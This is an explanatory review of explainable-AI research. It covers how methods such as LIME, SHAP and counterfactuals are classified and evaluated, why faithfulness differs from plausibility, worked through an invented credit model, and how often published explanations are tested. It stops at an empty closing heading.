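# Systematic Reviews of Explainable AI: What They Evaluate and How Explanations Fit into Software Development and Validation

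## What an explanation of an AI model is, and what a systematic review does

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of methods for explaining why a machine-learning model produced a given output. Van Lent and colleagues used the name in 2004 for software that could explain the behaviour of computer-controlled characters in simulation games. According to *XAIR* (2023), a review of XAI reviews, progress then slowed while researchers concentrated on predictive accuracy. Interest has since revived strongly. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) found 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at just twelve computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Few people can read a literature of that size, so researchers get much of their knowledge of the field from systematic reviews.

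### Models and explanations

Here, a model is a function that a computer has fitted to data. It takes an input, such as the details on a loan application, and returns an output, such as a score. Nauta and colleagues write the model as f, the input as x and the output as f(x). They define an explanation as any presentation of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour that people can understand. An explanation method is the procedure that generates one. In everyday usage, "explanation" can mean either the procedure or its product, but *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word for the procedure and uses the Latin term "explanans" for the product.

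A person can follow a short decision tree from input to output, so it needs no separate explanation method. Researchers call such a model interpretable, or a white box. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. Nobody can read a large neural network that way, so developers give such a black box a post-hoc explanation, one made for a model that already exists. The label "interpretable" still needs checking. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) note in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers regarded attention mechanisms, components of language models that weight some words above others, as interpretable by design until later studies cast doubt on this.

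Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output, such as why a bank turned down one application, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, suggest that people who must justify a single decision need a local explanation, while people looking for bias or scientific understanding need a global one.

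Four kinds of explanation recur throughout the literature.

- LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, makes many altered copies of one input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. People then read this simple stand-in, or surrogate model, in place of the complex one.
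- SHAP, the method of Lundberg and Lee, borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint profit among the people who earned it. Each feature of the input receives its average effect on the output, taken over every order in which the features could become known.
- A heatmap colours the parts of an image by their influence on the output. *Grad-CAM* (2016) computes one from signals passed backwards through an image-recognition network.
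- A counterfactual explanation names a small change to the input that would have changed the output. In the example of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, a bank tells an applicant with an income of £30,000 that £45,000 would have secured the loan.

LIME and SHAP both usually yield a feature attribution, a list that gives each input feature a number for its share in the output.

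### One credit model, two explanations

An invented credit model is small enough to show what can go wrong. It scores applicants by the formula

score = 0.1 + 0.2 × income + 0.6 × postcode

where a higher score is better and each feature is 0 or 1. Income is 1 if it exceeds a threshold, and postcode is 1 if the applicant lives in an area on the bank's preferred list. The application form also records debt, with 1 for low debt, but the formula has no term for it. An applicant with all three features at 1 scores 0.9.

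The loan officer receives two explanations of the 0.9 score. Explanation A attributes the score to income and low debt, while explanation B attributes it first to postcode and then to income. B describes the model accurately, because the score depends mostly on postcode and not at all on debt. The officer will probably still prefer A, because a careful lender would look at income and debt.

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Some researchers call faithfulness fidelity. A is plausible but unfaithful, while B is faithful but implausible to this officer. Plausibility and faithfulness can differ just as much in prose explanations. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out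 that a fluent and persuasive text can still miss the computations that influenced the output.

Mistaking a plausible explanation for a faithful one can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads a model's prediction of reoffending and an explanation of it, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here. One that looked wrong would at least have put the judge on guard. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than its model leaves something out, as even B does by giving only a ranking without the weights.

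SHAP can quantify B. Lundberg and Lee show that, for a linear model whose features vary independently, a feature's share is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. If the baseline is instead an applicant whose features are all zero, the shares are 0.2 for income, 0.6 for postcode and 0 for debt. With the constant 0.1, they add up to 0.9.

The choice of baseline can change how much each feature appears to contribute. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) describes a model in which recoding "male" from 0 to 1 changes gender's share from 0 to −10, although the model and the person remain the same. In the credit model, if nine applicants in ten have a preferred postcode and only one in ten has a high income, income receives 0.18 and postcode 0.06 when measured from that average, which reverses B's ranking. B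 is therefore faithful relative to the example's baseline of zero. A's claim about debt is wrong on either baseline.

The "observational" variant of SHAP, which takes account of what each feature reveals about the others, would nevertheless assign some importance to debt if low debt and preferred postcodes tended to go together. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Observational SHAP still assigned importance to body mass index, which the model did not use. They call such an attribution true to the data, and in a simulation built on gene measurements from leukaemia patients, it picked out more of the genes that drove the outcome. For a refused loan, they argue for the "interventional" variant, which assigns importance only to features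 the model uses, because the applicant wants to know about this particular bank's model. They tested both variants on real loan records by replacing applicants' features with average values, starting with the one each variant ranked highest. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional variant.

### Why looking at an explanation is not enough

If the bank regards any reliance on postcode as a fault, the formula above is a flawed model, and a sound model would use income and debt without postcode. Either model can come with a faithful or an unfaithful explanation, which makes four cases.

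| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound model** (uses income and debt) | Credits income and low debt. It looks right, and the officer rightly trusts the model. | Credits postcode. It looks wrong, and the officer may reject a good model. |
| **Flawed model** (uses postcode and income) | Credits postcode, as B does. It looks wrong, and the officer may dismiss an accurate explanation. | Credits income and low debt, as A does. It looks right, and the officer trusts a bad model. |

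The officer sees only the explanation, and each explanation occurs in two of the four cases. "Income and low debt" could be an accurate description of a sound model or an inaccurate description of a flawed one. "Postcode" could be an accurate description of a flawed model or an inaccurate description of a sound one. Dembinsky and colleagues make the same point with a pair of heatmaps, and conclude that a person who judges by appearance reaches the right verdict only when the model and the explanation are both correct. Unfaithful explanations can also credit factors that aren't in the table, which makes the officer's task harder.

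The officer lacks knowledge of the model, so more expertise in lending would not help. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation's faithfulness would not need the explanation. Readers can judge the explanation in the credit example only because they can see the formula.

### Three levels of evaluation

If inspection is not enough to judge an explanation, researchers need tests. Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted the possible tests into three levels, and most later reviews build on their scheme.

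Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with its intended users as they do their real work. For example, loan officers would decide actual applications with and without the explanation, and the researcher would compare their errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding standard for comparison, which is how much an explanation written by another person helps with the same task. These experiments directly test whether the system serves its purpose, but they are slow and expensive.

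Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but gives them a simpler task, so that lay people can take part. A researcher may ask them which of two explanations is better, or what change to the input would change the output. In forward simulation, participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. Someone who had learned from A would expect a high score for an applicant with a good income, low debt and an unlisted postcode, but the model gives that applicant 0.3.

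Functionally grounded evaluation, which many authors call computational evaluation, uses no participants. It calculates a proxy for an explanation's quality, such as the number of features the explanation mentions, or how far the score falls when a program deletes the features it credits. These tests are inexpensive and repeatable, but Doshi-Velez and Kim think they work best once experiments with people have shown that the proxy measures something worthwhile. Proxies can also conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that any two of three established faithfulness measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. This is a difficulty for lenders in the United States, who must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision.

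Which of the three levels gives the best evidence depends on the question, so testing with experts at work is not always best. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Its users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and would make better decisions, though none of the highlights would reflect what the model did. Success at a task is therefore good evidence that an explanation is useful, but testing whether it is faithful requires comparing it with the model's own behaviour. Computational tests attempt this comparison, and forward simulation approaches it by asking people to predict the model's outputs instead of rating explanations.

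### How a systematic review works

In a traditional literature review, the author decides what to include, largely from experience. In a systematic review, the reviewers instead follow rules that they publish, so that others can check the result. The practice became established in health care in the 1970s and 1980s, according to *Systematic review or scoping review?* (Munn, Peters and colleagues, 2018), and has spread to many other fields.

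Reviewers start with a question and criteria for which studies to include. They turn the question into a search string, a combination of phrases that they enter into named databases. For *XAIR*, the reviewers paired "explainable artificial intelligence" and three similar phrases with "review" or "survey", and searched for work from 2018 to 2022 in databases that included Scopus, IEEE Xplore and the ACM Digital Library. The search returned 1,327 results. Screening by title, abstract and keywords, which also removed duplicates and articles not in English, left 346, and a closer quality check left 227. The reviewers then coded the articles, which means recording the same kinds of facts about each one. About 44% of the articles were mainly about designing explanation methods, and about 23% concerned health care.

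Many reviewers report these steps according to PRISMA, a guideline whose current version is *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021). Under its 27-item checklist, reviewers should give, among other things, the full search strategy for every database, the number of people who screened each record, and the reasons for excluding studies that seemed to qualify. A flow chart shows how many records remained after each stage. PRISMA covers only reporting, so a review can follow every item and still have searched in the wrong places. Page and colleagues say that nobody should use PRISMA to judge how well reviewers did the work.

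Page and colleagues designed PRISMA mainly for reviews of health treatments, in which reviewers can often pool measured effects on patients. Reviews of XAI more often count and classify papers and metrics. Dembinsky and colleagues, who followed PRISMA, sorted the evaluation metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups. Nauta and colleagues coded papers against twelve qualities of a good explanation. These counts are good evidence of what researchers do, but a popular metric may still be poor.

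A scoping review also follows a protocol, but it has a broader question and aims to map a body of work. Munn and colleagues note that reviewers generally do not assess the studies in a scoping review for bias, which limits the practical advice they can give. Munn and colleagues also list examining how researchers study a topic as one purpose of a scoping review. By that description, several systematic reviews of XAI evaluation are close to scoping reviews.

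A metareview, which Page and colleagues call an overview, is a review of other reviews. It covers a lot of research quickly, but gaps in those reviews carry over to it. It can also make a method look better established than it is when several of the reviews have counted the same papers.

*XAIR* is a metareview that organizes its findings by the five usual phases of software development. In requirement analysis, the bank in the example would decide who needs an explanation and why. Design covers the form of the explanation and the screen where it appears. Implementation is the programming, often with existing XAI libraries. Evaluation tests the result, and deployment puts the system into everyday use.

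## How reviews classify explanation methods and judge their quality

To compare explanation methods, reviewers must decide how to group them and what makes an explanation good, and they disagree on both. The grouping matters because researchers often choose a test to suit the kind of explanation they have. Reviews also differ in their definitions, so two of them can use the same word, such as "fidelity", for different things.

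### One method in several classes

*XAIR* sorts explanation methods into four classes to help developers choose one. Feature importance methods score each input feature's importance. White-box models are readable models, such as decision trees, that imitate the black-box model. Example-based methods explain a model through cases, either typical members of the training data or counterfactuals. Visual methods produce plots. The best known is the partial dependence plot, which shows how a model's average output changes as one feature changes.

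Nauta and colleagues classified each method by six properties: the data it works on (images, text, tables and so on), the kind of model it explains, the model's task, the type of explanation, the problem the explanation addresses, and whether the explanation is post-hoc, built into the model or learned from sample explanations. They used 14 types of explanation, including heatmaps, decision rules, prototypes (representative examples), text and "other". They assigned types by the form of the explanation, regardless of how the method produces it, because tests are often specific to that form.

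Dembinsky and colleagues sort explanations into five types in VXAI, their evaluation framework: feature attributions, concept explanations, example explanations, white-box surrogates and natural language explanations. A concept explanation refers to something people recognize, such as the stripes in a picture of a zebra, whereas a feature attribution would score individual pixels. They count text as a natural language explanation only if it has new content. If a program merely inserts attributions into a sentence template, they recommend testing the attributions instead.

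LIME does not fit neatly into any of these schemes because it builds a surrogate model and outputs that model's weights as attribution scores for the features. *XAIR* lists it under feature importance but describes it as a white-box model built around a single data point. Nauta and colleagues list its scores under feature importance and its image version, which marks some patches of a picture as relevant and the rest as irrelevant, under "localization". They do not mention in either entry that LIME works through a surrogate. Dembinsky and colleagues cite LIME under both attributions and surrogates. They accept such overlaps because a metric designed for one type of explanation can often be used for another.

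Other kinds of explanation change class just as easily.

| Explanation | *XAIR* | Nauta and colleagues | Dembinsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Feature importance | Feature importance; localization | Feature attribution; white-box surrogate |
| Counterfactual | Example-based | No class of its own; depends on the form of the output | Example explanation |
| Concept explanation | Feature importance | Prototypes | Concept explanation |
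| Partial dependence plot | Visual | Feature plot | No matching type |
| Decision tree extracted from a neural network | White-box model | Decision tree | White-box surrogate |

The choice of class can change how someone tests the method. For white-box models extracted from a black box, *XAIR* describes a metric that compares the stand-in's outputs with the original model's. A developer who looks up LIME under feature importance will instead find tests that remove the important features and measure the effect. LIME could do badly on the first test and well on the second, because its linear stand-in may reproduce the outputs of a strongly curved model poorly but still identify the features that matter most.

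Dembinsky and colleagues judged that only 15 of their 41 groups of metrics could apply to all five types of explanation, even counting uses nobody had yet tried. Another 19 suit just one type.

### Why classifications multiply

Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 70 earlier surveys to find which properties they used to classify explanation methods. Most of the taxonomies were shallow, covered one sub-field, or served only to divide a survey into chapters. The few more detailed surveys each included properties that the others lacked. Many surveys covered a narrow subject, such as medicine, recommender systems or reinforcement learning, and seven dealt only with counterfactual and related explanations.

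Reviewers also sort methods for different purposes. A developer choosing a method wants to know what it will produce and which models it works with. Someone choosing a metric needs to know what form of explanation the metric accepts, and Dembinsky and colleagues based their types on this. A method like LIME, whose construction and output belong to different classes, will be classified differently depending on the purpose.

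Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, argues that any one existing approach to classifying methods may not be enough, and discusses three remedies: a new taxonomy that incorporates the old ones, a database of methods, and a decision tree for choosing among them. Versions of all three exist. Schwalbe and Finzel built a merged taxonomy that follows the steps of making an explanation system. A developer first defines the problem, meaning the model's task and how readable the model already is. The second step covers the component that produces the explanations, including its input, its output, how far users can interact with it and any formal constraints. The last step covers metrics, divided into Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels. Schwalbe and Finzel then described more than 50 methods by these properties instead of assigning each method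 to a single category.

Nauta and colleagues offer a database, a website where visitors can filter 312 papers by data, task and type of explanation. IBM's AI Explainability 360, a software toolbox, comes closest to a decision tree. According to Schwalbe and Finzel, its workflow follows a tree-shaped taxonomy.

These efforts have not produced a standard. *XAIR* and VXAI both appeared after the merged taxonomy, and each has its own list of classes. *XAIR* argues that the field is too broad and complex for any single taxonomy to be useful in practice. Describing a method by several properties seems better, at least for methods like LIME, because the description can include both the surrogate and the scores.

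### Twelve properties of a good explanation

Nauta and colleagues argue that explainability is a matter of degree on several scales. They collected the qualities that earlier authors had asked for, grouped different names for the same idea, and arrived at twelve properties, called "Co-12" because all their names begin with "co". The examples in the table use the credit model introduced earlier, whose formula is 0.1 + 0.2 × income + 0.6 × postcode. Explanation A attributes a score of 0.9 to income and low debt, and explanation B attributes it to postcode and then income.

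| Property | Meaning | In the credit example |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The explanation is true to the model. | B is correct. A credits debt, which the formula ignores. |
| Completeness | The explanation covers as much of the model's behaviour as possible. | "Postcode" alone would leave out income. |
| Consistency | Identical inputs get identical explanations. | A second run for the same applicant gives the same ranking. |
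| Continuity | Similar inputs get similar explanations. | A few extra pounds on an income well above the threshold change nothing. |
| Contrastivity | The explanation distinguishes this outcome from others. | It tells the officer why the score is 0.9 and not 0.3. |
| Covariate complexity | The features in the explanation, and their interactions, are easy to understand. | "Preferred postcode" is clear. A product of several coded fields would not be. |
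| Compactness | The explanation is short. | B names two features. |
| Composition | The format and organization make the explanation clear. | The bank chooses between a sentence, a table and a chart. |
| Confidence | The explanation includes accurate information about certainty. | The officer sees how sure the model is of its score. |
| Context | The explanation suits the user's needs and expertise. | A refused applicant wants to know what to change, and a developer may want the weights. |
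| Coherence | The explanation agrees with prior knowledge and beliefs. | A agrees with what a lender expects, and B does not. |
| Controllability | The user can interact with the explanation or correct it. | The officer can ask about a different income. |

The first six properties concern the content of an explanation. Compactness, composition and confidence concern its presentation, and the remaining three concern the user.

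The list's main strength is that it separates faithfulness, which Nauta and colleagues call correctness, from plausibility, which they call coherence. They insist that researchers evaluate the two separately.

They also divide completeness into two kinds. Reasoning-completeness is the extent to which an explanation describes the model's internal workings. A white-box model has it in full because every step is visible. Output-completeness is the extent to which the explanation accounts for the model's outputs. A surrogate trained only to copy the model's outputs can have high output-completeness and no reasoning-completeness.

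No explanation can score highly on every property. More complete explanations are usually longer, so completeness trades off against compactness. Authors also disagree about whether some properties are desirable. Some want an explanation to state how likely it is to be true, while others object that people are poor judges of probabilities.

The twelve properties are ones that authors have asked for, which is weaker evidence than a trial showing that each one helps users. Research on people supports several of them. According to Schwalbe and Finzel's summary, Miller concluded in a 2019 survey of philosophy, psychology and cognitive science that people want to know why one thing happened instead of another, select a few causes from a long chain, and find causes more helpful than probabilities, and that the listener's background matters. These findings are relevant to contrastivity, compactness,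 confidence and context. However, they describe how people explain things to one another, so they cannot show that an explanation with these properties accurately reflects a model.

### Seven desiderata, and what the shorter list loses

Dembinsky and colleagues compared Co-12 with other lists and reduced them to seven desirable qualities. They wanted only qualities that belong to the explanation itself and that a program could measure, at least in principle. Parsimony and plausibility concern how easily people can interpret an explanation, and the other five are technical.

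- Parsimony means that an explanation is brief and simple. It takes in compactness and covariate complexity from Co-12.
- Plausibility means that an explanation fits human expectations. It takes in coherence, contrastivity and most of context.
- Coverage means that the method can explain every case. Co-12 has no such property.
- Fidelity means that an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning. It combines correctness and completeness.
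- Continuity means that similar cases get similar explanations. It matches the Co-12 property of that name and adds resistance to deliberate manipulation.
- Consistency means that repeated runs on the same case give the same explanation. It keeps only part of the Co-12 property.
- Efficiency means that the method runs quickly and works with many kinds of model. Nauta and colleagues had left running time out because it does not directly affect the quality of an explanation.

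Composition, confidence and controllability have no counterpart among the seven desiderata of Dembinsky and colleagues. They say composition and controllability concern presentation, which a program cannot score. They treat a confidence figure as extra information that is itself an explanation, subject to the same seven desiderata. These reasons make sense for a review of automatic metrics, but a bank that used the seven as a product checklist would not check whether applicants can question an explanation or whether its format suits them.

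The treatment of context is harder to defend. Dembinsky and colleagues say that the needs of specific users are too subjective for proxies to measure. But Nauta and colleagues list two automatic tests for context, one of which calculates how costly or difficult it is for a person to act on a counterfactual. VXAI has a similar metric, "actionability", under another heading.

The merger of correctness and completeness loses the most. Dembinsky and colleagues acknowledge that the two are distinct in theory, but find them too closely interwoven to measure separately. They point out that an explanation misrepresents the model whether it omits an important feature or adds an irrelevant one. That is true, but the credit model shows why the distinction is still useful. Suppose that, among the bank's past applicants, everyone with a preferred postcode has low debt and nobody else does. An analyst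 could then fit this surrogate:

score = 0.1 + 0.2 × income + 0.6 × low debt

The surrogate gives every past applicant the same score as the real model. In the terms of Nauta and colleagues, it has perfect output-completeness on those applicants but is incorrect, because the real model does not use debt. The error appears only when someone with a high income, low debt and an unlisted postcode applies, and the surrogate gives 0.9 while the model gives 0.3.

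An analyst who had checked only the past scores could report perfect fidelity under VXAI. Dembinsky and colleagues recognize this problem and have a separate group of metrics that compare the reasons behind a surrogate's outputs with the reasons behind the model's. They found 3 publications proposing such metrics and 34 proposing metrics that compare only outputs.

Dembinsky and colleagues define consistency more narrowly than Nauta and colleagues. For methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs, Nauta and colleagues also require that two models with the same output for every input get the same explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues reject any general requirement of this kind, arguing that two models can make the same predictions for different reasons. The disagreement depends partly on which inputs are meant. The surrogate above and the real model agree on all past applicants but not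 on all possible ones, so they should get different explanations. If two programs agreed on every possible applicant, a method that used only inputs and outputs would have no basis for telling them apart, even if they reached their answers by different steps.

The reviews also list the same test under different qualities. In one test, researchers train a model on data with shuffled labels and check that its explanations differ from those of a properly trained model. Nauta and colleagues list this test under contrastivity, while Dembinsky and colleagues list it under fidelity. The meaning of "passed on fidelity" therefore depends on which list the researcher used.

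Dembinsky and colleagues rank fidelity first among the seven criteria, because an explanation that doesn't have to match the model could be anything. Consistency and continuity come next, then parsimony and plausibility, with coverage and efficiency as a bonus, though they say the order may change with the application. A method that always answered "debt" shows why fidelity has to come first. Its answers would be wrong every time, even though they would be short, instant, available for every applicant, identical on every run and plausible to a lender.

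### What a tester needs to see or change

VXAI also sorts metrics into five levels of contextuality, Dembinsky and colleagues' term for how much access a metric requires to the model and the data. The credit model can illustrate one metric from each level.

- At level I, the tester looks only at the explanation and the input. One metric is the explanation's size. B mentions two features, so its size is two.
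- At level II, the tester also observes the model. One metric checks whether a counterfactual really changes the outcome. Suppose an applicant with a high income and an unlisted postcode scores 0.3, and the counterfactual promises a score above 0.5 with a preferred postcode. The model gives 0.9 for that case, so the promise holds.
- At level III, the tester changes the input. One metric removes the features that the explanation credits and measures how the output responds. For the applicant who scored 0.9, changing postcode to 0 lowers the score to 0.3, while changing debt has no effect. That counts in favour of B and against A.
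- At level IV, the tester changes the model. One metric replaces the model's weights with random numbers. If the method still credits income and low debt, its explanation does not depend on what the model learned.
- At level V, the tester needs a case with a known right answer. One metric applies the explanation method to a readable model and compares the result with the model's actual workings. The credit formula would serve, because anyone can see that it uses postcode and income.

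Levels I to III test a particular explanation of a particular model, while levels IV and V test the explanation method under conditions the tester has altered or set up. A bank deciding whether to believe the explanation for one applicant's result will therefore learn more from the first three levels, but a researcher comparing methods may prefer the other two. Good results at level V may not carry over to everyday use, since a method that recovers a three-term formula may still fail on a large neural network.

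A metric's level also limits what it can measure. Nearly all parsimony and plausibility metrics belong to levels I and II, where the tester changes nothing. Every continuity metric requires changing the input or the model, because the tester has to see how the explanation changes in response. Fidelity metrics occur at all five levels.

Dembinsky and colleagues count actionability, a level I metric, among the metrics that target fidelity directly. This is odd, since the tester at level I never consults the model. Actionability measures whether a person could make the changes that a counterfactual suggests. An applicant may find it easy to reduce a debt, but that is no evidence that debt affects the model's output.

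### The metrics that VXAI found

Dembinsky and colleagues searched databases for existing surveys and followed their references back to the papers that first proposed each metric. They could not rely on an ordinary keyword search because "XAI" gave more than 200,000 results on Google Scholar, and researchers tend to introduce new metrics inside papers about new explanation methods and name them as they like. They last searched the databases in January 2025.

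The reviewers considered 1,459 papers, screened 866 in full and included 362. Only 6 of the 362 came directly from the database search. Another 39 came from a less formal search, which included colleagues' recommendations, and the remaining 317 came from following references. References lead only to older work, so the reviewers could easily have missed a recent metric that no survey had yet cited.

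The included papers proposed more than 400 metrics, many of them minor variants. The reviewers combined the metrics into 41 groups. Eighteen groups measure fidelity directly, and three more do so partly. Twelve measure plausibility, two measure coverage, two measure consistency, and one measures efficiency.

The number of metrics for a quality does not show how well researchers can measure it. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that coverage and efficiency have few metrics because they are easy to measure, coverage by checking whether an explanation exists and efficiency by timing the method. Fidelity has many metrics partly because nobody has found a generally accepted way to measure it. The counts also don't show which metrics are commonly used, because the reviewers excluded papers that only applied an existing metric.

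The largest group of metrics has proposals from 119 publications, the median group from 5, and eight groups from only one each. Attributions have received the most attention. The literature directly supports 25 groups of metrics for attributions but only 2 for natural language explanations, although the reviewers think 15 more could be adapted for text.

Few of the metrics have a threshold for a good score. *XAIR* cites one exception, a proposal that a counterfactual should change between one and five features. Without a threshold, a researcher can say that one method scored higher than another, but not that either is good enough for a bank to use. Dembinsky and colleagues recommend comparing each score with that of a random or naive explanation. This test is easy to pass, but it would catch methods that do no better than chance. They also recommend using several complementary metrics, and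 note that researchers have not agreed on how to combine the results into one score.

A method can also score well because it was designed to optimize the properties being measured. For example, many methods for producing counterfactuals search for a case that is realistic and close to the original, so grading their results on realism and closeness is circular. Dembinsky and colleagues cite Goodhart's law here, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.

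### Faithful to the model or to the world

The most important terms are also the least consistently defined. Early on, *XAIR* defines the fidelity of an explanation as how accurately it describes the model's behaviour. Its later section on evaluation defines faithfulness as whether the importance a method assigns to features matches their real-world importance. The two words are usually synonyms, but under these definitions an explanation can have high fidelity and low faithfulness, or the reverse.

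Suppose that income and debt actually determine whether people repay their loans, and postcode has no effect. Explanation A then describes the world correctly but the model incorrectly, and explanation B does the reverse, so B is better by the first definition and A by the second. The "true to the model" and "true to the data" variants of SHAP differ in a similar way.

If the bank's model relied on income and debt, as a sound model would, A would score higher under both definitions. The definitions give different rankings when the model has learned something false about the world. The real-world definition is wrong for a bank looking for such faults, because it gives a higher score to the explanation that doesn't reveal the fault.

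The same ambiguity affects a common test. *XAIR* describes removing important features and measuring how fast the model's predictive accuracy falls, with a faster fall indicating a more faithful explanation. But accuracy depends on real outcomes as well as on the model. Suppose the bank approves every score above 0.5. Under the formula, it then approves everyone with a preferred postcode and refuses everyone else. If half the people in each group would repay, the bank is right about half the time. If a tester then sets every postcode to 0, the model refuses everybody and is still right about half the time, since half would not have repaid. Because accuracy hasn't changed, postcode appears unimportant, even though removing it reversed the decision for every approved applicant. Measuring the change in the model's outputs would have detected this. According to Dembinsky and colleagues, researchers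 have used both versions of the test.

Nauta and colleagues clearly define correctness as how true an explanation is to the model, but their other terms need careful reading. They use "fidelity" for one test of output-completeness, which measures how often an explanation and the model give the same output. Another output-completeness test compares the predictions of an interpretable model or explanation with the true answers in the data. Dembinsky and colleagues exclude this kind of accuracy from their desiderata because it measures success at the original task, not agreement with the black box.

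The meaning of "interpretability" also varies. Nauta and colleagues treat it as a synonym for explainability. *XAIR* uses it to mean how understandable an explanation is to people, so even an unfaithful explanation could be highly interpretable. Schwalbe and Finzel's definition is stricter, requiring that people be able to explain the model's decisions and also understand its purpose.

The largest group of metrics in VXAI combines tests of faithfulness with tests of plausibility. Its 119 publications compare explanations with a "ground truth", a supposedly correct explanation that comes with the data. In 50 of them, the data are synthetic, so the researchers know which features determine the right answer. Nauta and colleagues accept such a test as evidence of correctness if the researchers also check that the model learned the intended rule, for example by showing that it is almost perfectly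 accurate. In the other 69, people supplied the ground truth, for example by marking the words or parts of an image they considered important. Dembinsky and colleagues state that comparisons with human annotations generally measure plausibility, but they keep both kinds of comparison in one group and count it towards both plausibility and fidelity. If loan officers wrote the ground truth for the credit model, they would probably list income and debt, and explanation A would get a perfect score.

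## How often published explanations have been tested

Several groups have counted how often researchers test their explanations. The share of papers that tested explanations with people ranges from about half in one medical field to less than 1% in the largest count. Much of this variation arises because the reviewers counted different kinds of papers and differed in what they accepted as a test.

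### Papers at the large computer-science conferences

Nauta and colleagues searched the titles of papers at twelve conferences from 2014 to 2020 for words such as "explainable" and "interpretable", and found 606 matches. They removed workshop papers, tutorials and similar items, and any paper that did not introduce, apply or evaluate an explanation method. Of the 361 papers left, 312 introduced a new method. The reviewers read the main text of each paper, but not the appendices, and recorded how the researchers had evaluated their explanations.

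In 33% of the 312 papers, the only evidence was anecdotal. The researchers showed a few explanations that looked reasonable, and may have picked the best ones. Researchers ran quantitative tests in 58% of the papers and user studies in 22%, and some did both. Only 23% of the user studies involved experts in the relevant field, or about 16 of the 312 papers.

Over the period, quantitative testing became slightly more common and purely anecdotal evidence less common, while the share of user studies stayed near 20%. Nauta and colleagues see a maturing field, but most of the papers with quantitative tests covered only one or two of the twelve Co-12 properties. In 73 papers, researchers measured exactly one property, often coherence (plausibility). Coherence and output-completeness were tested most often overall, ahead of correctness. A paper can therefore count as quantitatively evaluated even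 if nobody has checked whether its explanations are faithful.

In a newer count, *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) studied 617 papers on explainability from three machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, mostly from 2023 and 2024. They used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. Researchers proposed a new method in 77% of the papers, claimed to have tested faithfulness in 56%, reported a user study in 11%, and formally defined explainability or interpretability in only 11%. So in at least 45% of the papers, researchers claimed to test faithfulness without formally defining what they wanted from an explanation, which makes it hard to say what those tests confirmed.

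Moshkovitz and colleagues used the language model only to identify what each paper claimed, because they did not trust it to judge whether the tests were sound. To check its answers, they randomly picked 25 paper-question pairs and answered the questions by hand. Their answers matched the model's on 22 of the 25 (88%). With a sample this small, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of agreement is roughly 70% to 96%. The sample also covers each question only about once, so it can't be used to estimate the error rate for the question about user studies.

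The 11% is probably about right as the share of papers that claim a user study, though the evidence for this is indirect. If the model had misclassified 12% of the papers with user studies and 12% of those without, it would have labeled at least 12% of all papers as having one, even if none did. It labeled fewer than that, with a share between 9% and 11% at every conference.

Counterfactual explanations are a useful special case because they are meant to tell people what they could change. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 117 papers on them and found user studies in 36 (31%). Many of those studies tested counterfactuals in general, often against no explanation. Of 100 papers that introduced a particular method, 25 had a user study of that method, and only 7 had one that compared it with another method, which is the kind of study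 someone choosing between two methods would want.

### Cancer imaging

Medical researchers involve people more often, perhaps because they have easier access to doctors. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 371 studies from 2017 to 2024 that applied explanation methods to scans such as CT, MRI, ultrasound and mammography. It found that 193 of them (52%) validated the explanations in some way. Over 70% of the ultrasound and mammography studies did so, compared with under 45% of the CT and MRI studies.

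In 104 of the 193 studies, the validation consisted mainly of asking doctors or other users. Another 74 combined several approaches, usually expert opinion and something else. Eight compared the explanations with established clinical knowledge, and ten used quantitative metrics. (These figures add up to slightly more than 193 because the categories overlap.)

Some of the 74 studies had metrics too, as the ten did. But Fotopoulos and colleagues report that most of the metrics measured the quality of the model's predictions, such as how well it separated patients with and without a disease, rather than the quality of the explanations.

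The expert reviews have a different weakness. Researchers typically tested plausibility by asking whether an explanation agreed with how doctors reason. Suppose a model has learned to recognize a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images, but an unfaithful heatmap highlights the tumour instead. A radiologist would approve the heatmap, and the study would be counted in the validated half.

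The 52% figure may also make testing look more common than it is, because the reviewers counted some evaluations that the researchers had not described as validation and left out studies that mentioned explainability only superficially. Outsiders can seldom run the missing tests, because only 65 of the 371 studies had any shared code.

### The 0.7% figure

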